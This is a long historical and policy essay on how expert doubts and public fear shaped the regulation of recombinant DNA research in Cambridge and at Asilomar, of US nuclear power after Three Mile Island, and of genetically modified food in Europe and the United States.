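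Companies also helped write rules that suited them. Biogen's first enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The company then worked with officials on a new version, which the council passed by eight votes to one in April 1981, with Vellucci against. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions. It got an annual inspection instead. The industry council's model ordinance later left approvals to boards of health instead of public hearings. This somewhat resembles regulatory capture, although companies in Cambridge still had to follow safety rules that federal law didn't require them to follow.

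Recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge have been entirely about nuisances and housing, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023). The gene-splicing rules remain even though the fear behind them has faded, and they no longer depend on the federal government. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), if the NIH ever abolishes its guidelines, the last version will stay in force in the city.

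### The argument over Asilomar

Historians often contrast Asilomar with Cambridge. *A Controversy On Tape* associates Asilomar with self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge with participation and openness. Susan Wright, who had raised the issue at the University of Michigan, and Charles Weiner, who recorded interviews with the participants for MIT, became leading critics of how scientists had handled the controversy. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science, law and democracy relate, have since extended the criticism to Asilomar's influence on later debates. The critics mainly object that scientists reduced the question of what people wanted from genetic engineering to a narrower one about laboratory accidents, which made scientists the natural people to answer it.

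One omission was ownership of the basic technique, which Stanford and the University of California had applied to patent. King later complained that scientists had talked about freedom of research while they were filing patents and starting companies. Another omission was biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Meselson, who campaigned against such weapons, was not at the conference, and thinks Meselson would have improved the discussion of that threat. The geneticist George Church, who was a student in Gilbert's laboratory, says the debate in Cambridge also ignored deliberate misuse.

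The critics' most basic objection was that participants at Asilomar discussed how the research should proceed and took for granted that it should. Jonathan Beckwith, who had helped to isolate the first bacterial gene in 1969, refused to use recombinant DNA, saying he did not want to contribute to a technology that he expected to have "profound and harmful effects on this society". No level of containment could meet that objection, because it applied even if the bacteria were harmless.

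*Trust in Science*, a 2017 article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later explanation that the scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Sidney Udenfriend, a member of the NIH advisory committee, warned of "brush fires" if communities became involved in decisions about biohazards.

Asilomar's defenders can reply that safety was the urgent question and the only one a few days of discussion could settle. Even Wald, who wanted a debate about altering human beings, conceded in 1977 that safety was "a smaller and more handleable subject". *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* credits Asilomar with providing a way to learn about risks and reconsider them, which let scientists loosen the rules when the early fears proved exaggerated. A conference that had also tried to settle patents, weapons and human heredity might have produced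 no rules.

The defenders can also point to Cambridge, where the citizens' board left out most of the same questions as the scientists. Sullivan had told the board to consider public health, and its report called the philosophical issues profound but "beyond the scope of our charge". Park and Thacher admired the board but regretted that it had not asked who would gain from the research or what the alternatives were. Replacing experts with residents changed whom the rules covered and who oversaw them, but the agenda still depended on whoever wrote the board's instructions.

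This weakens the idea that the agenda was narrow simply because scientists were left to decide, but it does not fully answer the critics. The board at least said that society should discuss the wider questions, and that scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, clergy, a union official and members of the public raised cloning, eugenics and profit, but none of this led to national rules. The critics are right that neither Asilomar nor the Cambridge board took up these questions, though it is much harder to say whether either could have dealt with them well.

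### Later Asilomars

Gene editing revived the model in 2015. Biologists had learned to use CRISPR-Cas9, a system borrowed from bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place, and it seemed possible that someone would soon make changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. In January a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, including Berg and Baltimore, met in Napa, California. They published an article that strongly discouraged making such changes in patients for the time being and called for open discussion. In December an international summit in Washington went further, concluding that clinical use would be irresponsible without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

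The second condition reopened the question that Asilomar had left out, but the summit gave no way to tell when society agreed. The restraint also proved weaker than in 1974, when the biologists were few enough to know one another and most depended on the same funders. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos.

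In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting on AI at Asilomar. Most of the guests were AI researchers from universities and companies, joined by some economists, lawyers and philosophers. They agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The agenda was much wider than in 1975 and included autonomous weapons, the sharing of economic benefits and human control over AI. But the participants did not pause any research, and they set out nothing like the containment levels from 1975, which answered a narrow question in enough detail for the NIH to enforce.

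Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, for a conference called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Historians and other scholars of science helped shape it, and this time the programme included biological weapons, along with AI and organisms designed for release into the environment.

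## How public fear of nuclear power became rules

The residents of Cambridge took up the issue of gene splicing after worried scientists brought it to them. The early doubters of nuclear power were also mostly insiders, although people usually remember a public revolt against the experts. In the 1950s, when these insiders had doubts, most Americans liked the idea of atomic electricity.

### Doubts inside the programme

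Lanouette (1985) cites a September 1945 poll in which 56% of Americans called atomic power "the greatest invention in over 1,000 years". By about 1960 a nearby atomic plant was a status symbol for a modern city, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. But Lanouette writes that soon after the war many researchers had already decided that atomic power's cost and radiation hazard outweighed its promise.

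The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated reactors. In 1956 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside specialists, wrote in a letter that not enough was known to be sure a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC did not publish the letter and let construction begin. Trade unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

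In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) what would happen if a large reactor about 30 miles from a city released much of its radioactive material. In the worst case they expected 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. When Brookhaven updated the study for bigger reactors in the mid-1960s, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release the update until 1973.

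The most public dispute among insiders was about emergency cooling. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and at first give off heat at about 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes, and emergency pumps don't flood the core. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

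Nobody knew whether a full-size reactor would behave the same way. Objectors raised the question in so many licensing cases that the AEC took it up in one national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and lasted about a year and a half. Daniel Ford, a young economist working with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that its safety calculations were not cautious enough. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments.

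The AEC tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973. Congress abolished the agency the following year, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in 1975. In larger tests that began in 1978, the water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than calculated. Like the biologists in 1974, the laboratory researchers had been right that the hazard had not been measured, though later measurements supported the optimists.

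The researchers who testified were a minority. Cohen and Lichter wrote in the early 1980s that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy. They repeated an argument that critical press coverage, influenced by a small but vocal group of scientists, had turned the public against it. But the critics in the cooling dispute included some of the people who knew the experiments best, so the number of experts on each side was a poor guide to whom to believe.

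### When opposition became a majority

Americans objected to reactors near their homes before they objected to reactors in general. In 1976, 48% favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In October 1978 the Harris poll still found about two supporters for every opponent. But when Harris asked about a plant in the respondent's own community, 56% were against and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal from earlier years. The Harris figures come from a review of more than forty polls, published in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

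Accounts differ on when a majority came to oppose new nuclear plants anywhere. Lanouette says it happened after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. A Cambridge Reports poll just before the accident found 53% in favour and 29% against. The review in Resources covers the same series of polls but finds supporters still ahead nine months after the accident, though their lead in the Harris poll had fallen from 26 points to 12. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, says that Chernobyl turned ambivalence into firm opposition in 1986. IEEE Spectrum's account of his analysis instead says that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s and that Chernobyl had little effect. The early 1980s are the better date, because Lanouette reports that about 60% already opposed new plants in late 1985, before Chernobyl.

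Many of those people were content to keep the existing plants. In the same polling, 54% thought the country should keep using nuclear energy. In March 1999, Rosa's source found 60% against building more plants, while a poll that month reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) found 45% in favour of using nuclear energy and about a third against. Gallup has asked about use since 1994 and has found a majority against it only once, in 2016, when 54% were opposed (Common Dreams, 2016).

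The industry's decline began before any of these majorities formed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress, noted that every plant then operating or under active construction had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. Supporters comfortably outnumbered opponents in the mid-1970s, so majority opinion cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors.

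### From objection to delay

Under American law, anyone whose interests a reactor might affect could ask for a hearing before the AEC licensed it, even if most people supported the plant. Those admitted could call witnesses, question the utility's engineers and appeal to the courts. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh environmental damage for itself throughout the licensing process. The agency granted almost no licences for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures.

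Rules also changed while plants were under construction. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency equipment because cables for systems meant to back each other up ran close together. The NRC later required barriers or separate routes for such cables, in existing plants as well as new ones. Moving a cable costs far more in a half-built plant than on a drawing, because one crew has to tear out finished work while others wait.

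Delay is expensive even when nothing is rebuilt, because utilities borrow much of the money. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion in labour and materials, spread evenly over construction, and the utility pays 10% interest. The utility owes about $1.35 billion on opening day if construction takes six years, and about $1.87 billion if it takes twelve.

Objectors and builders both caused delays. California's Diablo Canyon plant took 17 years and $5.6 billion, according to Lanouette. After construction started, geologists reported an earthquake fault a few miles offshore, so the plant needed strengthening. Campaigners had fought the plant for years when, in 1981, the owner discovered that its engineers had used the wrong diagrams for some of the earthquake supports.

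Voters sometimes decided directly on nuclear power. In 1976 Californians voted about two to one against a proposition to restrict it. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, though their first shutdown came only in 1999, and Italy ended its programme after a referendum in 1987.

### Three Mile Island

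Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had been running commercially for 12 weeks when its pumps stopped at four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Backup pumps started, but two valves that someone had closed two days earlier blocked their water. Another valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and shut down the emergency cooling pumps. By half past five the reactor had lost more than a third of its cooling water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

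Nobody died in the accident at Three Mile Island. The containment building held, and the average dose to people nearby was well below that of a chest X-ray. But the public first heard about the accident from a radio station, whose traffic reporter had wondered why firemen were gathering. For days officials warned, mistakenly, that a hydrogen bubble might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area, and more than 100,000 people left.

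The clean-up at Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. The NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year, then required better instruments, control rooms and operator training throughout the industry. It also ruled in 1980 that a plant needed an approved emergency plan for the surrounding ten miles before it could run at full power. This gave local governments considerable leverage. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that it could not evacuate residents safely in an accident at the nearly finished Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in planning. Lanouette wrote that finishing the plant, after 12 years and $4.2 billion, passed for success in the industry. Shoreham ran only at low power for tests, and its owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

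Judged by deaths, Three Mile Island was among the least serious industrial accidents of its time. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic explained its large effects by the warning people saw in it. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people know roughly how trains fail. A small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm people far away, who expect worse to follow. He compared the effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, spreading from the victims to the company, the industry and sometimes other technologies. People saw the strongest warnings in accidents involving hazards they rated high on dread and unknown risk, as they did nuclear power.

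Polls support part of this. In three national surveys soon after the accident, between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that it had been a freak event. But the review in Resources also shows that some opinions changed little, including views about having a plant nearby. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was 30%, only two points higher than six months earlier. So the largest costs probably came more through regulators, lenders and county governments than through a sudden shift in public opinion. *Nuclear reactions*, a journal article on attitudes after the accident, adds that recognition of public distrust helped counter the industry's pressure for looser rules.

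People also had better reason to see the accident as a warning than the death toll suggests. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they caught the mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about it, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. People had good reason to fault the industry for being slow to learn from its own near-accident.

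### How much regulation added to the price

Supporters of nuclear power often say that fear led to regulation and regulation made reactors unaffordable. The physicist Bernard Cohen made this case in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*. He reported that between the early and late 1970s new requirements raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. He argued that tighter rules, through the added materials, labour and delay, had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation.

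Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and a critic of the industry, also blamed safety requirements for most of the increase. In 1981 he calculated that the real cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants, which also faced new rules. But he thought the stricter requirements were a sensible response to the growing number of reactors, because if the number doubles, each reactor has to become twice as safe to keep the expected number of accidents the same.

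Later researchers found that other causes mattered more than Cohen allowed. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published a history of reactor costs, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. For American plants begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, costs rose by 187%, so much of the increase came before the accident. Plants still unfinished when the accident happened in March 1979 ended up costing between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Rules that took effect when plants were at different stages of construction can explain some of that sixfold range, but all the plants had the same national regulator. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that excluding interest hides much of the cost of delay, which is one of the main ways regulation could raise the price.

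In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down nuclear construction costs item by item. They found that "soft" costs beyond the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation still adds to some soft costs, because inspections and redesigns also need supervisors.

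The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similarly mixed view in 1984, listing uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems, increasing regulation and public opposition as reasons for utilities to avoid new reactors. Electricity demand, which planners had expected to keep growing quickly, fell in 1982. Utilities had committed to large reactors before any had been completed, and some had underestimated how hard they would be to manage. But several utilities had kept to their budgets and schedules under the same regulations. Lanouette counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before Three Mile Island and another 61 by late 1985, which fits a decline that the accident made worse but did not start.

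Nobody has isolated how much of the cost increase came from public fear alone. Even if regulation caused half of the increase, some of the rules came from insiders who had found real faults, such as the cables at Browns Ferry. The evidence shows that regulation was expensive, but not that reactors would have been cheap if the public had been less afraid.

### Was the fear mistaken?

Critics of the public's fear of nuclear power start by comparing death rates. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.07. At those rates, a large plant generating eight terawatt-hours a year would cause nearly 200 deaths a year if it burned coal and about one every two years if it were nuclear. The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents do not change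 the comparison much. A United Nations-backed forum estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and Japanese authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so these deaths add about 0.06 per terawatt-hour.

When fear has stopped a reactor, coal has often supplied the electricity instead. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from pollution as fossil fuel plants ran more. The name "nuclear power" also seems to reduce support. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its risk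 figures, without knowing which technology the figures described.

The public's defenders can accept all of these figures, because their objections are mostly about harms that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the loss of a town. Chernobyl and its aftermath forced about 350,000 people to move, and more than 150,000 left their homes after Fukushima. Only one death at Fukushima has officially been attributed to radiation, and critics of the evacuation say that fear killed more people than the reactors did. But the accident caused the evacuation, and officials had to order it before anyone knew how much radiation would escape.

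Fukushima also gave people a reason to doubt the official probabilities. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above its defences, but had not acted on the result by March 2011. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulators had come to serve the industry (regulatory capture). The official probability of a meltdown was wrong, so multiplying it by the consequences would have given a falsely reassuring estimate of the risk.

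The other long-standing complaints are about secrecy and waste. The AEC withheld Brookhaven's second estimate, and in polls after Three Mile Island, consistent majorities accused the plant's operator of hiding the danger. The United States still has no permanent store for used reactor fuel, so many people who never had a say will have to live with it. The critics are right that the public overestimated the deaths and that coal was worse for health, but a resident can still object to the secrecy or to having had no say.

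### Public support and looser rules

American opinion has since moved back towards nuclear power. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% favoured its use in March 2025 and 35% opposed it. Pew Research Center finds that support for expanding it has grown by about 15 points in both parties since 2020. The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025), from a firm that long polled for the industry's trade association, reported 72% in favour and 28% against. Those figures add up to 100%, so the survey seems to leave out people without an opinion.

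Support is still weaker close to home. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed building a plant in their area and 45% favoured it. Sixty per cent of men favoured a local plant, compared with 31% of women. In 2001, 63% of people had opposed a local plant and 34% had favoured one.

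Several European countries that had planned to give up nuclear power are also reconsidering. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. In April 2025, two years after Germany closed its last reactors, a survey by the polling firm Innofact found that 55% of Germans favoured a return to nuclear power and 36% opposed it. The survey was for Verivox, a website that compares energy prices.

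In the United States, Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to license reactors more efficiently and consider the benefits of nuclear energy. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear capacity, partly to supply data centres, and signed several orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14300, set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors and directed the NRC to revise its regulations and reconsider its radiation standards. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules. Patel (2026) suggests in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it may be the most consequential in a generation.

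The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It lets companies use test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military, though they must explain how their own design and site differ. In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Detroit reactor in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says the committee will concentrate on new designs, emerging problems and other issues important to safety. It would still have reviewed the Detroit reactor, whose design was new, but it is more likely to miss an unnoticed fault in a familiar design, like the cables at Browns Ferry.

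The most disputed change is to radiation protection. For 50 years NRC licensees have had to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In the summer of 2026 the agency proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the limits. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes the replacement as a graded approach, with precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

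Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra dose adds a proportional risk of cancer and no dose is entirely safe. The usual estimate is about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. The public limit of 100 millirem a year is a thousandth of a sievert, so a year at the limit would give a person about a one in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer from the radiation. Among 20,000 people, that is one death added to the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths expected anyway. No health survey could detect it, so neither side can settle the argument by counting cases.

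Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". A consultant who favoured the change said that ALARA had given companies a moving target, and the industry's association said the industry would keep doses down anyway. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the cap. The NRC's public case for dropping ALARA relies more on clarity and on the margin it sees below the existing limits than the NIH's case for relaxing its gene-splicing rules, which could draw on studies of the laboratory strain and the virus experiment in mice. Brumfiel (2026) reported in late August, in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, that the change was still being prepared.

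The NRC has also changed the hearings that objectors have used since the 1960s. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings that often took years should finish in about a year, or six months for the simplest cases. They will start as soon as the agency accepts an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. That will cut interest costs, but it may leave objectors arguing about a plant before they have read the staff's findings. The courts may not help them much either. Farah's *Appeals court backs NRC on climate, aging risks for nuclear plants* (2026) reports that in July 2026 environmental groups lost a case arguing that the NRC should have done more to assess harm. People who live near a proposed plant are the most likely to ask for a hearing, and a local plant is the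 only form of nuclear power that most Americans still oppose.

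## How public fear of genetically modified food grew as experts' fear faded

In 1974, some biologists feared gene splicing enough to stop their own experiments, but hardly anyone else had heard of it. By 1986 most molecular biologists had stopped worrying, and the NIH no longer applied its rules to most work with the E. coli strain K-12. Companies were preparing to put engineered organisms into fields and food. That autumn the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, commissioned telephone interviews with 1,273 American adults.

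### A vague fear

Only 18% of the sample had heard of any danger from genetically engineered products, and 12% could name one. Yet 52% thought such products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger to people or the environment, the office reported in *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology* (1987). So at least a third of the sample expected a serious danger without having heard of any.

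When interviewers named possible harms from releasing engineered organisms, 61% of respondents thought the organisms were at least somewhat likely to create antibiotic-resistant diseases, 57% to cause birth defects, and 42% to change rainfall. But no more than 18% called any one harm very likely.

Most people still wanted the technology. When asked to assume that it posed no direct risk to humans, 96% approved of genetic engineering for new cancer treatments, 87% for disease-resistant crops and 66% for larger game fish. These answers mainly measure support for the goals, because respondents had been asked to set aside the best reason for doubt. Few people objected to the technique itself. Among those who had heard of using it on plants and animals, 24% thought it morally wrong to create hybrids that way, while 26% of those who had heard of ordinary crossbreeding thought that was wrong.

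In *The Future of Biotechnology*, another chapter of the same report, 77% of respondents agreed that the potential danger made strict regulations necessary, and 55% agreed that the risks had been greatly exaggerated. At least 32% must have agreed with both. They may have thought that strict rules could handle a modest danger, or they may have tended to agree with whatever the interviewer read out. A large majority, 82%, supported small field tests. When the interviewers described a test of frost-preventing bacteria in the respondent's own community, with no direct risk to people, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

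Most of the public called GM food unsafe in Pew's 2014 survey, but that survey and other later polls asked different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. The clearest American increase is in answers to a question that Pew repeated, with the share who thought GM food was worse for their health than other food rising from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

Many people may have no settled view on GM food. In 2019 and 2020, Pew asked people in 20 countries whether it was safe and let them answer that they did not know enough to say. In the median country, more than a third chose that answer, while 48% called GM food unsafe and 13% called it safe.

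### From the laboratory to the field

The first big American dispute over releasing an engineered organism was about a bacterium meant to protect crops from frost. Ordinary *Pseudomonas syringae*, which lives on leaves, makes a protein around which ice crystals form, so plants that carry the bacterium freeze at temperatures they could otherwise survive. Steven Lindow and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on crops before the ordinary kind settled there. The NIH, whose 1976 guidelines had forbidden any release, approved a small field test in 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects.

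Some scientists also had doubts. Ordinary *P. syringae* drifts into clouds, where it may help rain form, so an altered strain that replaced it over a wide area might in theory affect the weather. That is probably why the interviewers in 1986 asked about rainfall. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually approved a test. In April 1987, after vandals had pulled up many of the plants, a worker in a hooded protective suit sprayed a strawberry patch in California, and newspapers printed photographs of the spraying.

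The evidence that had reassured molecular biologists was of little use here. K-12 was safe largely because it could not survive outside the laboratory, but an organism meant for farms has to. Ecologists were now the relevant specialists, and their fear had faded less than that of the scientists who built the organisms. A 1989 report for the Ecological Society of America supported careful field tests but recommended that regulators assess organisms by their traits and the places where people would release them.

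### Soybeans and mad cow disease

Patents gave people another reason to object. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that inventors could patent an engineered bacterium, and companies later patented crops. Monsanto's soybeans, which American farmers began planting in 1996, survived the company's weedkiller, Roundup. Farmers who bought the seed agreed not to save any of the harvest for replanting. They got easier weed control and Monsanto sold both products, but Europeans who ate the soybeans got no benefit they could notice. If people lose nothing by refusing a food, even a tiny suspected risk is a good enough reason to refuse it.

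Refusing GM food was difficult, though, because American exporters mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones and food companies used soya in a large share of processed foods. British shoppers could choose whether to buy GM tomato purée, but they had no similar choice about the GM soya in biscuits.

Genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the worst year of the scandal over BSE, or "mad cow disease". British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but on 20 March the government announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the ministry that had vouched for beef was now vouching for GM food, and shoppers had good reason to doubt it.

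It is hard to establish how much of the opposition BSE caused. The timing fits in Britain, although GM tomato purée kept selling for some time after the announcement. It fits less well in Austria, which did not find its first case of BSE until 2001. In April 1997, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, had already signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. BSE probably strengthened British opposition, but Europeans could object to GM food without it.

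### Europe's halt in approvals

Since 1990 the European Community had required companies to get permission before releasing any genetically modified organism, whatever its traits. A company applied to one country's government, and the other governments could object. In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize although most of the governments opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned the maize anyway.

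The last approvals under this system came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. A few governments had enough votes to prevent a decision, so the halt took effect without a law. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

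By then the European Union had adopted the rules the five governments wanted. A company must submit its evidence to the European Food Safety Authority, whose scientists assess the risks to health and the environment. The Commission then proposes a decision and the national governments vote on it. The governments have rarely reached the large majority needed to approve or reject a proposal, so the Commission usually decides alone, as it did with the maize in 1997.

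The labelling rule covers food made from GM crops even if none of the altered DNA is left. Oil from GM soybeans is chemically almost the same as oil from ordinary ones, and laboratory tests cannot reliably tell them apart, so the label depends on paperwork. Each business in the chain must tell the next that the product is GM and keep the record for five years. But meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed need no label. Most of the GM crops that Europe imports become animal feed, so the rule does not cover the main way GM crops reach European meals.

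A label on the oil makes little sense as a warning of danger. It makes more sense as a way to let people refuse a kind of farming, much as a label on eggs tells shoppers how the hens lived.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's halt on approving GM crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that several European countries had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe could require approval in advance. The halt was over by then, and the ruling made little difference to shoppers because supermarkets had already removed most GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

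In 2015 the EU went further and let each country ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy or land use. More than half the member states did so. Governments no longer had to present objections about farming or ownership as findings about health, which had been one of the problems in the trade dispute.

### The American rules

The White House published its own policy in June 1986, a few months before the survey. Under the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, three existing agencies would apply existing laws to the products of genetic engineering. Officials reasoned that the technique was not dangerous in itself, so a risky tomato should face the same scrutiny however it was bred. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most foods from new crops would need no special approval or label. Companies could consult the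 agency about safety before selling these foods, and generally did.

In practice, how a crop was made still affected its regulation. The Department of Agriculture regulated plant pests, and because engineers often used DNA from a bacterium that causes plant tumours, the department regulated many GM crops as possible pests. A breeder who produced the same trait without that DNA could avoid the review.

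Americans ate GM food for two decades without labels identifying it. Vermont began requiring labels in July 2016. Within weeks Congress replaced the state's law with a national standard, and since January 2022 companies have had to comply with the Department of Agriculture rule that implements it. The required word is "bioengineered", which many shoppers would not have seen before.

| | European Union | United States |
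|---|---|---|
| Reason for special rules | Genetic engineering | The traits of the product, in principle |
| Safety review before sale | Compulsory | Voluntary for most foods |
| Food with no detectable altered DNA left | Needs a label | Exempt under the 2018 rule |
| Accidental traces allowed without a label | 0.9% of an ingredient | 5% of an ingredient |

In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had been wrong to exempt refined foods such as oils.

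Industry had long argued that labels would frighten people. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk tested this in 2018 by comparing surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's labels appeared. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. The evidence comes from one small state over a short period, but it supports the view that some of the opposition came from a lack of choice.

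### What scientists have found about safety

The most thorough American review is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the National Academies published in May 2016. A committee of 20, led by the entomologist Fred Gould, examined more than 900 publications. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems.

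Part of the evidence came from comparing countries. Americans and Canadians had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe had eaten very little. If the food caused a common disease, its rates in the two regions should have diverged. The committee compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, autism and other conditions, and found no such pattern. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one because the two populations differ in many other ways. The committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are difficult to detect.

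The committee was less positive about the crops' effects on farming. In many places where farmers relied on GM crops, weeds had evolved resistance to weedkillers, and the committee called this a major agricultural problem. National data also showed no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. The committee advised regulators to test new plant varieties with new traits that could be hazardous, regardless of how breeders had made them.

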